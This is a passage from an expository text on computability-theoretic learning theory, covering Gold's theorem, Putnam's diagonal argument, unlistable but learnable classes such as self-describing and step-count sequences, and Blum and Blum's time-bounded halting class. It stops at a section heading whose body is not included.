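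Belot also shows that, for 0–1 sequences, plain enumeration can reproduce any predictor that always answers. If we sort the programs from step 2 by the length of their starting strings, the first program that fits the data starts from a string no longer than the data, because the program that starts from the data itself also fits. Its next term after the data is therefore P's forecast. Even weighted voting gives the same forecasts as plain enumeration along some other list. Voting reduces the number of errors, but it does not let predictors handle more classes.

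No computable list of total programs covers all computable sequences, so no predictor that always answers can succeed on all of them. Putnam showed this limit on predictors in 1963 by a direct diagonal argument.

### Guesses that do not finish

Suppose a learner outputs a total program for every finite string of data, including strings that no member of the class begins with. Running it on all finite strings gives a computable list of total programs, which contains the final guess for every sequence it learns. Zeugmann and Zilles use this argument to prove that the classes with such a learner are exactly the listable ones.

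So a learner that succeeds on an unlistable class must, for some data, either output nothing or propose a program that runs forever on some input. We can rule out the first possibility, because any learner can be replaced by one that always outputs a guess and reaches the same final guesses. The learner must therefore sometimes propose programs that run forever on some input, and it can't screen them out, because no program can decide which programs halt on every input.

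The learner need not make these faulty guesses on the sequences it is supposed to learn. Consider the class of all computable sequences whose first term is the number of a program that computes the whole sequence. The learner outputs the first term as its guess, which is correct for every member of the class. For other sequences, the first term may be the number of a program that never finishes. The class is not listable. To make a list from this learner's guesses, we would have to know which first terms belong to members of the class, and that requires knowing which programs are total. Balbach's Isabelle proofs confirm that some classes outside NUM have a learner that guesses only total programs on the members.

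## Proving that no learner succeeds on a class

We can prove that a class is learnable by giving one learner and checking that it works, but to prove that a class is not learnable, we have to rule out every possible learner. The standard proofs take an arbitrary learner and use its outputs to construct a computable sequence in the class on which the learner fails.

### Doing the opposite of each forecast

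The simplest case is a computable predictor P that always gives a forecast for the next term of a sequence of 0s and 1s. We can build a sequence on which P is always wrong by making each term the opposite of what P forecasts from the terms before it. This sequence is computable because P always gives a forecast.

For example, suppose P finds the previous occurrence of the latest value and forecasts the value that followed it. If there was no previous occurrence, P forecasts 0.

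| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Term | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the fourth term on, this sequence repeats 1, 1, 0, 0. A predictor that always predicts the opposite of the term two places back makes no errors on it after the fourth term, but the same construction yields another sequence on which that predictor fails.

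Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who sought rules for how strongly any given evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a system of rules as the design of a learning machine. He required that it eventually give each next term of any computable pattern a probability above one half, and that its probabilities be computable in a certain weak sense. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short proof that no fully computable system meets the first requirement. The proof builds a sequence by choosing, at each step, a next term to which the system gives a probability of at most one half. Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

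Putnam thought scientists avoid this problem by proposing theories and using the earliest one that still fits the evidence. Sterkenburg replies that this works only if someone proposes the right theory, so the method has no advantage over Carnap's. If a program supplies the proposals and each one is a total program, the method is identification by enumeration, and the list omits some computable sequence.

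In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several methods of prediction, one of which takes a weighted average of all computable probability rules. This average converges to the correct forecasts on every computable sequence, but, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, it is not computable. Leonid Levin later made Solomonoff's approach rigorous using a weaker notion of computability, but a generalised form of Putnam's argument shows that this does not avoid the problem either.

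### Predictors that may not answer

If P sometimes runs forever, we can get stuck waiting for a forecast to contradict. To avoid this, we take the terms chosen so far and run P in parallel on all their finite continuations until it gives a forecast on one of them. We keep that continuation, add the opposite of the forecast, and search again. If every search succeeds, the result is a computable sequence on which P makes infinitely many errors. If some search never ends, P gives no further forecasts on any sequence that begins with the terms chosen so far. In both cases, P fails on some computable sequence.

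Belot credits this result to Podnieks, who also found a partial predictor whose error rate tends to zero on every computable sequence. Given n terms, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one reproduces all n terms and gives a value for the next, which becomes the forecast. A program that causes a wrong forecast no longer fits the data, so it can't cause another. In the first million terms the predictor uses only programs 0 to 19, so it makes at most 20 wrong forecasts. It may fail to answer at first, but if program N computes the sequence, it always answers once it has seen 2ᴺ terms. The errors may never stop, because the predictor keeps adding new programs. No predictor that answers on every input can match this error rate, since each one is wrong about every term of some computable sequence.

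### Gold's theorem

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner learns every computable sequence in the limit. The proof uses the same kind of search, this time for a change of guess. Let L be a learner that always outputs a guess, which we can assume without reducing what learners can learn, and let s be any finite string of terms. Consider the sequence that continues s with 0s forever and the one that continues it with 1s forever. If L kept the guess it made after s on both, it would settle on one program for two different sequences. So if L learns both, its guess must change after enough 0s or enough 1s.

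1. Start with the empty string and note L's guess.
2. Try adding 0, then 1, then 0, 0, then 1, 1, and so on, until L's guess differs from the one noted.
3. Keep the extended string, note the new guess and go back to step 2.

If every search succeeds, the strings grow into an infinite sequence. We can compute any term by running enough rounds, and L changes its guess infinitely often on this sequence. If some search never ends, L settles on the same program for two different sequences, so it fails to learn at least one of them.

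For example, one learner for sequences that are constant from some point on shortens the last run of equal terms to a single term. It then guesses the program that outputs the shortened list and repeats its last term forever. With no data, it guesses the program that outputs only zeros.

| Round | Terms kept so far | Sequence that the guess computes | Additions tried | Sequence that the new guess computes |
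|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 (no change), then 1 | 1, 1, 1, … |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | 0 | 1, 0, 0, … |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, … | 0 (no change), then 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, … |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, … | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … |

The construction produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and the learner changes its hypothesis at every term after the first. This sequence is not in the learner's own class, so the learner still learns every sequence in that class.

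The search can also go on forever. For example, a learner that always guesses the program numbered by the first term never changes its guess. If the first term is 0, it guesses program 0 for both 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, …, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The proof shows that every learner fails on some sequence, but it gives no general method for finding that sequence, because we can't always tell whether a running search will end. Zeugmann and Zilles show that no such method exists. Suppose a procedure could turn every learner into a program for a computable sequence that the learner fails to learn. Applying it to a list of all learners, modified so that they always output a guess, would produce a listable class of sequences. Identification by enumeration learns every listable class, so some learner on the list would learn the whole class, including the sequence that the procedure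 produced as one this learner fails to learn. For predictors that always answer, however, Putnam's construction turns the predictor's program directly into a program for a sequence that the predictor fails to predict.

The theorem also depends on the learner being a program. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum showed that a learner could succeed on all computable sequences if it were given answers to a certain problem strictly easier than the halting problem.

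Randomness in the data does not help either. Bienvenu and colleagues studied sequences of tosses of a biased coin whose probability of heads is a computable number. They proved that no learner can settle on a program for the exact probability of every such coin, even though the frequency of heads gives better and better approximations.

### Weaker kinds of success

Behaviourally correct learners, which may keep switching between correct programs, cannot learn all computable sequences either. In the proof Kötzing gives, we search for a continuation of the data after which the learner's current guess produces a value at some place not yet reached. We then give the sequence a different value there, so the guess is wrong, and repeat. If the learner succeeded on all computable sequences, every search would end, because after enough added zeros the learner would guess a correct program, which produces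 a value at every place. The learner would then guess wrongly infinitely often on the constructed sequence, contradicting the assumption.

A learner can succeed on all computable sequences if each guess may also be wrong at finitely many places. Kötzing describes such a learner. After n terms, it guesses a program that, on input x, runs each of the programs 0 to n for up to x steps on every place seen so far. The guessed program then picks the lowest-numbered one that reproduces all the data and outputs that program's value at x. If no program qualifies, it outputs 0.

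Let p be the lowest-numbered program that computes the target. Every lower-numbered program gives a wrong value or runs forever at some place. Once the data include such a place for each of them, none can reproduce the data. From then on, for every large enough x, p has time to reproduce the data, and the guess is correct at x. The guess can still be wrong at smaller x, and the number of errors may grow as more data come in.

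### Locking sequences

A learner that succeeds on a sequence whose terms arrive in a fixed order eventually stops changing its guess. Learning is more complicated when the data can arrive in many orders. Suppose the target is a set of numbers and the learner sees its members one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. The learner must settle on a program that lists exactly the members of the set.

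Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that if a learner succeeds on a set A whatever order its members are presented in, some finite string of members of A is a locking sequence. After that string, the learner's guess is correct, and no further members of A change it, in any order. *Applications of Arithmetic Complexity and Priority Arguments in Algorithmic Learning Theory* (Beros, 2013) proves this with an argument that resembles Gold's.

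Suppose there is no locking sequence. If the guess after some string of members of A were wrong and no further members could change it, we could follow the string with a list of all the members, and the learner would settle on a wrong guess. So every string of members can be extended with more members that change the guess. We build a sequence by alternately adding such an extension and the next member from a fixed list of A. Every member of A eventually appears, but the learner never settles, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds on A whatever order the members appear in.

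Locking sequences can turn a learner into a decision procedure for an undecidable problem. For example, take the class that contains the halting set K and, for every number x, the set K ∪ {x}. Suppose a learner succeeds on this class, and let σ be a locking sequence for K. For any x, we can show the learner σ, then x, then the members of K one by one.

- If x is in K, the data consist only of members of K, so the guess never changes.
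- If x is not in K, the target is K with x added. The guess after σ is a program for K, which is now wrong, so the guess must change at some point.

A change of guess therefore confirms that x is not in K, and if program x stops on its own number, x is in K. We could then decide K by waiting for one of these to happen, but K is undecidable, so no learner succeeds on this class in the limit. A behaviourally correct learner can learn the class by always guessing "K together with everything seen so far".

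Blum and Blum also showed that a learner that succeeds whenever a program generates the order of the data can be converted into one that succeeds on data in any order. The new learner looks for the first string of observed members that still appears to be a locking sequence and outputs the original learner's guess after that string. A proof that no learner succeeds on a class of sets therefore needs to consider only computable orders.

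### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

Let Z be the class of sequences that are zero from some point on, and let D be the class of computable sequences whose first term is the number of a program for the whole sequence. Each class has a simple learner, described earlier. The learner for Z removes the final zeros, and the learner for D outputs the first term. But no learner succeeds on every sequence in the union of Z and D. Blum and Blum proved this result, known as the non-union theorem, in 1975.

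Suppose L learns both classes, and take any finite string s. The sequences s, 0, 0, 0, … and s, 1, 0, 0, 0, … are both in Z, so L must eventually give them different guesses. A search for a continuation of s that changes L's guess therefore always succeeds. Starting with any number i and repeating this search forever gives a computable sequence f_i on which L never settles.

We still have to show that one of these sequences is in D. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program that uses its own number in its calculations, so we can choose j such that program j computes f_j. Then f_j starts with j, the number of a program that computes it, so f_j is in D. But L changes its guess infinitely often on f_j, so L does not learn D.

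The two learners are hard to combine. Suppose the data so far are 7, 0, 0, 0 and program 7 has produced 7, 0, 0 but is still running on the fourth input. If program 7 never finishes, the target can't be the sequence in D that starts with 7, and the learner should guess that only zeros follow. If program 7 is only slow, the target may be in D and have nonzero terms later. A learner that waits for program 7 may wait forever, while one that guesses zeros whenever the program is slow may have to change its guess back to program 7 again and again.

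Z is listable, so adding even a listable class to a learnable one can produce an unlearnable class. The union of two listable classes is always listable, since we can alternate between their lists. Zeugmann and Zilles present Bārzdiņš's stronger result that no behaviourally correct learner succeeds on the union of Z and D. A learner for a class also learns every part of it, so this is another proof that neither kind of learner learns all computable sequences.

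Two specialised learners may therefore not combine into one general learner, even when each works perfectly on its own class. Zeugmann and Zilles illustrate an alternative, team learning, with robots that explore a planet whose dynamics could follow one of several models. If no single robot can learn under all the models, we can send one robot per model, and the mission succeeds if any of them learns correctly. A team of two is enough for Z and D, but the definition does not require anyone to know which member is right.

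A single learner can imitate such a team by alternating between the guesses of its two members. On any sequence in Z or D, at least half of the learner's guesses are correct in the long run. Podnieks studied learners that must be correct with a given frequency and found that the classes they can learn change only at the frequencies 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For example, learners that must be correct 40% of the time can learn exactly the same classes as those that must be correct 50%.

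### Testing learnability mechanically

These proofs all rely on special features of a class. For several common models of learning, no program can decide in general whether a class is learnable. Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, proved this for binary classification in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, for online learning and for learning from a teacher.

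In the PAC model, a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly as accurate as the best one in the class. For classes like those below, such a learner exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of positions at which the sequences in the class take every combination of 0s and 1s.

For each Turing machine M, Caro defines a class of 0–1 sequences with finitely many 1s. A sequence may have a 1 at place n only if M, started on an empty tape, has not halted within n steps. If M halts after exactly K steps, the sequences can vary only at places 0 to K − 1, so the VC dimension is K. If M never halts, the sequences can vary at every place and the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore PAC learnable exactly when M halts, and a program that tested PAC learnability would solve the halting problem.

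For example, the five-state busy beaver halts after 47,176,870 steps, so its class has VC dimension 47,176,870 and is learnable. Nobody knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, so nobody knows whether its class is PAC learnable. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) gives another short argument for undecidability, which also covers PAC learning when the learner must be a program.

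Caro also constructs a class whose learnability is true but unprovable in a given axiom system, such as ZF, provided the system is consistent. Each place in a sequence stands for a pair of theorems of the system, and a 1 is allowed only where one theorem is the negation of the other. If the system is consistent, no such pairs exist, so the class contains only the zero sequence, which is trivial to learn. If it is inconsistent, every statement is a theorem, so the class has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable. A proof within the system that the class is learnable would therefore prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

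Caro's classes are all listable, so they are all learnable in the limit whether or not M halts. They therefore can't show that learnability in the limit is undecidable. The same is true of any class we describe by a computable list of total programs. Whether a family of sets is learnable becomes a difficult question when we describe the family by programs that list each set's members, and the learner sees only members.

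Beros determined exactly how difficult this question is. Logicians classify such questions by how many alternating quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") they need. The halting problem is at level 1, written Σ₁, because a program halts if there is a step at which it stops. A Σ₂ question has the form "there is a number such that for all numbers", and each further level adds another quantifier. A question is complete for a level if every other question at that level reduces to it.

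| Question | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Does a given program halt? | Σ₁ |
| Does a given computable class have finite VC dimension? | Σ₂ |
| Is a given family of sets learnable with a single, final guess? | Σ₃ |
| Is it learnable in the limit? | Σ₄ |
| Is it learnable in the behaviourally correct sense? | Σ₅ |

The VC dimension entry comes from earlier work that Caro cites, and the three entries for families of sets are Beros's. The result for learning in the limit relies on Blum and Blum's theorem about computable orders. The definition would otherwise refer to all possible orders of the data, which are infinite objects that no single number can encode. The theorem allows it to refer only to computable orders, which can be identified by the numbers of the programs that generate them.

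Putnam's trial and error procedures, which may change their answer a finite number of times, can decide every Σ₁ question but none that is complete for Σ₂ or a higher level. So no program can take a description of any family of sets and always eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the family is learnable in the limit.

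## Learning a class that no procedure can list

Because no general test for learnability exists, we have to examine classes one at a time. To show that a class is learnable but not listable, we must prove both that some learner succeeds on every member and that every computable list of total programs misses a member. The two standard examples are the class of sequences that start with a program for themselves and the class of sequences that record how long programs run.

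### Sequences that start with their own program

We call the computable sequences in the class D from the non-union theorem self-describing, because the first term of each, in place 0, is the number of a program for the whole sequence. A learner that outputs this term as its guess never changes it. No two sequences in D share a first term, so the learner can also announce after one term that it has finished.

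It is less clear that such sequences exist. Suppose program p computes some sequence and we replace the first term with p. The new sequence needs a new program with a different number, q, and replacing the first term with q changes the program again. Kleene's recursion theorem solves this problem by letting a program use its own number. For any computable procedure F with two inputs, there is a program e that, on every input x, does what F does on e and x.

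The proof takes three steps.

1. Let s(p, q) be the number of a program that contains the number q and, on input x, runs program p on the pair (q, x). Writing this program is mechanical, so s is computable.
2. Let d be a program that outputs F(s(q, q), x) on the pair (q, x).
3. Let e = s(d, d). On input x, program e runs program d on the pair (d, x), which outputs F(s(d, d), x), and this is F(e, x).

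If F(e, x) is e, the theorem gives a program that outputs its own number on every input, so the constant sequence e, e, e, … is self-describing. *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) illustrates the theorem with a robot that has a transparent front. The robot stands before a mirror, copies its own program onto a writing board, and uses the copy in its calculations.

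To show that the class is not listable, take any computable list of total programs and let ψ(i, x) be the value of row i in column x. Let F(e, 0) = e, and for x ≥ 1 let F(e, x) = ψ(x − 1, x) + 1. By the recursion theorem, some program e outputs F(e, x) on each input x. This program is total because every program on the list is, and its sequence is self-describing because the first term is e. But the sequence differs from row i in column i + 1, so it is not on the list. If the list starts with the zero sequence, the squares, the primes and the powers of 2, the missing sequence starts e, 1, 5, 8, 17.

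Zeugmann and Zilles give a different proof, which also shows how large the class is. For any computable sequence g, the recursion theorem gives a program e that outputs e, g(0), g(1), g(2), .... Every computable sequence therefore appears in the class, shifted one place to the right. If a list covered the class, deleting the first term of each listed sequence would produce a list of all computable sequences, which is impossible. By Gold's theorem, no learner succeeds on all computable sequences, but adding this one term at the start of each makes the problem trivial.

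A version of the class uses only 0s and 1s. Belot calls a 0–1 sequence self-describing if it starts with k zeros and then a 1, and program k computes the whole sequence. A predictor can forecast 0 until the first 1 appears, count the zeros to find k, and then run program k, so it makes only one error.

Belot uses a game to show that this class is large. Two players take turns adding a finite string of bits to a growing sequence, and Player 2 wins if the infinite result is outside a given class. If the class is listable, Player 2 has a computable winning strategy, which is to add in round n a bit that differs from the n-th listed sequence at that position. No computable strategy wins against the self-describing 0–1 sequences, a result that Belot credits to Lance Fortnow and colleagues. Suppose Player 2 follows a fixed computable strategy and Player 1 adds k zeros and a 1 in every round. The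 resulting sequence S_k is computable from k, so by the recursion theorem some program k computes S_k. For that k, S_k is self-describing, so Player 2 loses.

### Sequences of step counts

The class consists of the step-count sequences of all total programs, where the x-th term of program i's sequence is the number of steps program i takes on input x. Each sequence is computable, since we can run program i on x and count the steps.

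A learner can use identification by enumeration here, with all programs as candidates, including those that are not total. This method fails when the terms are the programs' outputs, because the learner may wait forever for a candidate's value. When the terms are step counts, each term limits how long the learner has to wait. If the x-th term is y, the learner runs program i on x for y steps, and program i fits that term only if it stops at exactly step y.

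Suppose the data are 3, 5, 7, 9 and the first four programs have these step counts, which are invented for the example.

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | never stops | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | never stops | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

After the first term, all four programs fit and the learner picks program 0. When the 5 arrives, it runs program 0 on input 1 for five steps. The program is still running, so the learner moves to program 1. The 7 rules out program 1 in the same way, and the 9 rules out program 2. Program 1 would have run forever on input 2, while program 2 would have stopped on input 3 three steps later. The learner can't always tell whether a program would run forever or only stop too late, but it doesn't need to, because the program is wrong in either case.

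As with any list, the learner eventually discards every candidate before the first correct one, program n. From then on, it guesses the program that runs program n on x and outputs the number of steps program n takes.

No learner for this class can signal that it has finished. One Turing machine reads its whole input and then stops. For every m, another machine does the same but takes one extra step when the input is m. The two step-count sequences agree before place m, and m can be as large as we like. A machine can also add an extra step on any finite set of inputs, so we can force a new mind change each time the learner settles, as with the sequences that end in zeros. The number of mind changes therefore has no fixed limit.

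The proof that the class is not listable uses domination. Suppose a computable list of total programs covered all the step-count sequences. Then some computable function b would dominate every sequence on the list. But we can write a program that, on input x, computes b(x), idles for b(x) + 1 more steps and stops. This program is total and always takes more than b(x) steps, so b does not dominate its step-count sequence.

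Both halves also work for other complexity measures, such as memory. Zeugmann and Zilles require only two conditions, due to Manuel Blum: the complexity is defined exactly when the program stops, and a program can check whether the complexity of program i on input x equals y. Idling need not increase complexity under such a measure, so their proof uses the recursion theorem instead. For any total computable f, they construct a program that uses its own number to check whether its own complexity on x is at most b(x). If it is not, the program outputs f(x). If it is, the program would have to output one more than its own output on x, which is impossible, so this case never occurs. The program therefore computes f with complexity above b(x) on every input.

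### What each learner gives up

A learner that outputs a total program for every finite string of data can learn only listable classes. The learners in the two examples violate this condition in different ways.

The learner for self-describing sequences makes faulty guesses only on data from outside the class, where the guessed program may run forever or contradict the terms already seen. No learner for the class can avoid such guesses entirely. Suppose one always guessed a program that fitted the data, even data from outside the class. We could then write a program that outputs its own number e, and then at each later place outputs 0 if that would change the learner's guess and 1 otherwise. If a 0 would leave the guess unchanged, the guessed program has a 0 at that place, so a 1 must change the guess. The learner therefore changes its guess at every later term of a self-describing sequence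 and never settles on a program for it.

With step counts, the learner can always find a guess that fits the data. To handle data from outside the class, we can add candidates that output a finite string followed by zeros, and we can still check every candidate. However, some guesses will be programs that run forever on some input, even when the data come from the class.

To see that this is unavoidable, suppose a learner guessed only total programs on data from the class. We could then write a program that stops at once on input 0. On input x + 1, it computes its own step counts for inputs 0 to x, gives them to the learner, and runs the guessed program to get a forecast v for the next step count. It then idles for v + 1 steps and stops. The data given to the learner always begin the step-count sequence of some total program, because we can modify any Turing machine to stop after a fixed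 number of steps without changing the runs that finish sooner. The guess is therefore total by assumption, so our program always finishes. But it always takes more steps than the learner forecasts, so every guess the learner makes about this program is wrong.

| | Self-describing sequences | Step counts of total programs |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the data | The first term is a program for the whole sequence | Each term is the running time on one input |
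| Mind changes | None | No fixed limit |
| Can a learner guess only total programs on members? | Yes | No |
| Can a learner fit all data, even from outside the class? | No | Yes |

### The objection that the examples are artificial

The self-describing sequences may seem an unsatisfying example of a class that can be learned but not listed. Stephan and Zeugmann call such examples "a bit artificial", since the learner only has to read a code from its input. Belot adds that the code depends on how we number programs. A learner built for one numbering can't be expected to do well on sequences whose codes come from another.

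One reply is that self-description occurs in nature. Stephan and Zeugmann mention that cells contain descriptions of themselves, though they think some criticism remains justified from a learning-theoretic point of view. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case points out that John von Neumann's design for an automaton that copies itself has essentially the same overall plan as the reproduction of a single-celled organism. Stephen Kleene told Case that the recursion theorem had helped him understand von Neumann's construction, while Case had used the construction to understand Kleene's proof. But a cell's description of itself serves to build the next cell, and it doesn't follow that the regularities a scientist studies begin with a program for predicting them.

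Case also argues that self-referential proofs are "harbingers of natural examples". Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem with a sentence that refers to itself, and later logicians found quite natural statements that are true but unprovable in the same kind of system. This is only an analogy, so it can't guarantee a natural example for every such theorem. For listing, though, the step counts already provide a natural example, since nobody has deliberately put a code in them. Each term gives the running time on one input, and the learner must work out which program has those running times. Stephan and Zeugmann count this class among the few natural classes outside NUM in the literature.

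Evidence from prediction also suggests that codes are not the only source of extra power. No predictor that always answers can match the error rate of Podnieks's predictor, and Belot points out that this predictor does not rely on a code in the data.

However, the step-count example depends on unboundedly large values. A term that is only 0 or 1 can't record a running time, and Zeugmann and Zilles show that for sequences of 0s and 1s, enumeration with checkable candidates learns only classes that can also be learned by listing. Suppose we can check, for every candidate i, place x and value y, whether candidate i has value y at x. If only 0 and 1 are possible, we can check both and write 0 if neither is correct. This makes every candidate a total program and leaves the correct candidates unchanged, so the class is listable. When any number may occur, checking 0, 1, 2 and so on never ends if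 the candidate has no value at x, so we can't fill the gaps this way.

A learner for an unlistable class of 0–1 sequences therefore needs a way to discard candidates even when it cannot check their values. The self-describing 0–1 sequences make this possible with a code. The remaining question is whether any natural class of 0–1 sequences makes it possible without one. Stephan and Zeugmann found very few classes that might, and the one they studied is a class of time-bounded halting sequences that Blum and Blum had proposed in 1975.

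## Separating learning from design with time-bounded halting

Blum and Blum's class, B, consists of computable approximations to the halting set K. Each is defined by a total program whose step count t(x) never decreases as its input x grows. The sequence has a 1 at place x if program x halts on input x within t(x) steps, and a 0 otherwise. B contains every sequence of this form.

Each member is computable. To find bit x, we run the limit program on x, count its steps, and then run program x on input x for that many steps. Suppose the limit is t(x) = 10 + 2x and the first eight programs have the following invented stopping times.

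| Place x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program x stops at step | 3 | never | 12 | 5 | never | 40 | 7 | 100 |
| Limit t(x) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Bit x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A 1 always means that program x is in K. A 0 can mean that program x never stops, as at places 1 and 4, or that it stops after the limit (a late stop), as at places 5 and 7.

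Every member of B has infinitely many late stops, because a member with only finitely many would agree with K at all but finitely many places, and K would then be decidable. A larger computable time limit turns some late stops into 1s, but infinitely many remain.

### What a late stop shows about the limit

Suppose we see the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 but do not know the limits. The 0s at places 4 and 5 look the same, but we can run the programs for as long as we like. Program 5 stops at step 40. Since bit 5 is 0, the limit t(5) must be less than 40, and so must t(0) to t(4), because the limits never decrease. Program 7 stops at step 100, and bit 7 is also 0, so t(6) and t(7) are at most 99.

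The 1s give lower bounds on the time limits. Program 2 takes 12 steps and bit 2 is 1, so t(2) and every later limit are at least 12.

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on t from this place alone | ≥ 3 | none | ≥ 12 | ≥ 5 | none | ≤ 39 | ≥ 7 | ≤ 99 |
| Range of t, given that limits never decrease | 3–39 | 3–39 | 12–39 | 12–39 | 12–39 | 12–39 | 12–99 | 12–99 |
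| True limit | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |

The ranges are wide, but the learner doesn't need to find the true limit. It only has to find a program for the bits, and many limits can produce the same bits. For example, a constant limit of 30 gives the same eight bits.

Program 4 never stops, so place 4 alone gives no information about the limit. The cap for place 4 comes from place 5. There are infinitely many late stops, so every place has one after it and eventually gets a cap. To compute a cap for place x from the sequence, we run the programs at all later places with bit 0 in parallel until one stops. That program's stopping time is greater than the limit at its own place and therefore greater than t(x).

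In the class of step-count sequences from the previous section, each term gives a time limit for checking a candidate. A single bit is too small to hold a time limit. In B, the time limit for one place comes from another place, which works only because the limits never decrease.

### The learner

Stephan and Zeugmann give a learner that works for B and for similar classes built from other sets. Its candidates are all the programs, in order of their numbers, and each one is a possible source of the time limit. For each candidate e, let G(e) be the program that does the following on input x:

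- It runs program e on the inputs 0 to x and checks that the step counts never decrease.
- If they don't, it outputs the bit that program e's limit gives at place x.
- If the step counts do decrease, or if program e never finishes on one of these inputs, G(e) runs forever.

After reading n terms, the learner runs each test for at most n steps. It discards candidate e if any of three things happens at a position x in the data.

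1. G(e) outputs a bit at place x within n steps, and the bit differs from the data.
2. Bit x is 0, program x stops on its own number within n steps, and program e has not finished on input x by the time program x stops.
3. Program e finishes on input x + 1 within n steps, but in the same number of steps it has not finished on input x.

The learner then guesses G(e) for the smallest e that it has not discarded.

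We first check that the learner never discards a correct candidate e, meaning one for which G(e) computes the whole target sequence. A correct candidate never gives a wrong bit, so rule 1 does not apply. If bit x is 0 and program x stops at step 40, a correct candidate must finish on x before step 40, so rule 2 does not apply. Its step counts never decrease, so rule 3 does not apply either.

We also have to check that the learner eventually discards every wrong candidate. If G(e) outputs a wrong bit somewhere, rule 1 removes it once the learner has had enough steps to see this. Otherwise G(e) must run forever on some input, and there are three ways this can happen:

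- Program e takes longer on some input than on the next one. Rule 3 removes it.
- Program e runs forever on some input but finishes on a later one. Then there are two neighbouring inputs such that it runs forever on the smaller and finishes on the larger, and rule 3 removes it.
- Program e runs forever on every input from some z on. Take any late stop at a place x ≥ z. When program x stops, program e is still running on input x, so rule 2 removes it.

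The last case needs a late stop beyond z, which always exists because there are infinitely many late stops. The learner therefore settles on the first correct candidate, as in identification by enumeration.

Suppose the first five programs have these step counts, again invented, and the data come from the limit 10 + 2x.

| Candidate | Steps on inputs 0, 1, 2, … | Why the learner discards it |
|---|---|---|
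| 0 | 5 on every input | Its limit is too short for program 2, which stops at step 12, so it gives a 0 where the data have a 1 (rule 1) |
| 1 | 10, 12, 14, never, 18, 20, 22, … | It finishes on input 4 at step 18 and is still running on input 3 (rule 3) |
| 2 | 10, 12, 14, 16, then never on any input | It is still running on input 5 when program 5 stops at step 40 (rule 2) |
| 3 | 60 on every input | It is still running on input 5 when program 5 stops at step 40 (rule 2) |
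| 4 | 10 + 2x | Never |

After 40 steps on input 5, the learner can't tell candidates 2 and 3 apart. Candidate 3 would finish 20 steps later, and candidate 2 would run forever. Both are wrong. Candidate 3 would allow program 5 enough time to stop and would therefore give a 1 at place 5.

Until it has seen about 40 terms, this learner may guess G(2), which gives the right bits at places 0 to 3 but runs forever on every later input. As with the step counts, the guess is faulty even though the data come from a member of the class.

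As with the step counts, no learner for B can keep to a fixed number of mind changes or always announce correctly that it has finished. Once the learner has a correct guess, we can choose a place it has not yet seen where the computation halts, but only after the time limit. We then raise the limit at that place and all later ones, enough to turn the 0 there into a 1. The new limit never decreases, so the new sequence is in B, and the learner must change its guess.

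### An inseparable pair

Blum and Blum proved in 1975 that B is learnable but left open whether it is listable. Stephan and Zeugmann proved 24 years later that it is not. Their proof assumes that a list of total programs covers B and uses late stops to compute an upper bound on the limit of each sequence on the list. It then combines these bounds into one computable function that dominates every limit, which is impossible.

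The list may also contain sequences from outside B. If a row consists only of 1s, a search for a late stop would never end, because the row has no 0s. The proof therefore uses a recursively inseparable pair to stop the search on such rows.

Two disjoint sets of numbers are recursively inseparable if no total program outputs 1 on every member of one and 0 on every member of the other, even if it may output either value on numbers in neither set. A standard example is the set P₀ of programs that output 0 when run on their own number and the set P₁ of programs that output 1 when run on their own number. Suppose some computable set C contained all of P₁ and none of P₀. Let c be the number of a program that outputs 0 on every member of C and 1 on every other number.

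- If c is in C, then program c outputs 0 on its own number, so c is in P₀. But C contains no member of P₀.
- If c is not in C, then program c outputs 1 on its own number, so c is in P₁. But C contains every member of P₁.

Both cases are contradictory, so C does not exist.

The proof about B needs such a pair in which one set is K. The other set, H, must contain only programs that never stop on their own number, and a procedure must be able to list its members. We build H from the example. For each x, let r(x) be a program that ignores its input, runs program x on x, stops if the result is 0 and runs forever otherwise. If x is in P₀, then r(x) stops, so it is in K. If x is in P₁, then r(x) never stops, and we put it in H. To list H, we run all programs on their own numbers side by side and add r(x) whenever program x outputs 1. A program that separated H from K could separate P₁ from P₀ by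 testing r(x) instead of x. Since P₀ and P₁ are inseparable, H and K are too.

It follows that every computable set that contains all of H also contains infinitely many members of K. If it contained only finitely many, removing them would leave a computable set that contains H and misses K.

### Why no list covers B

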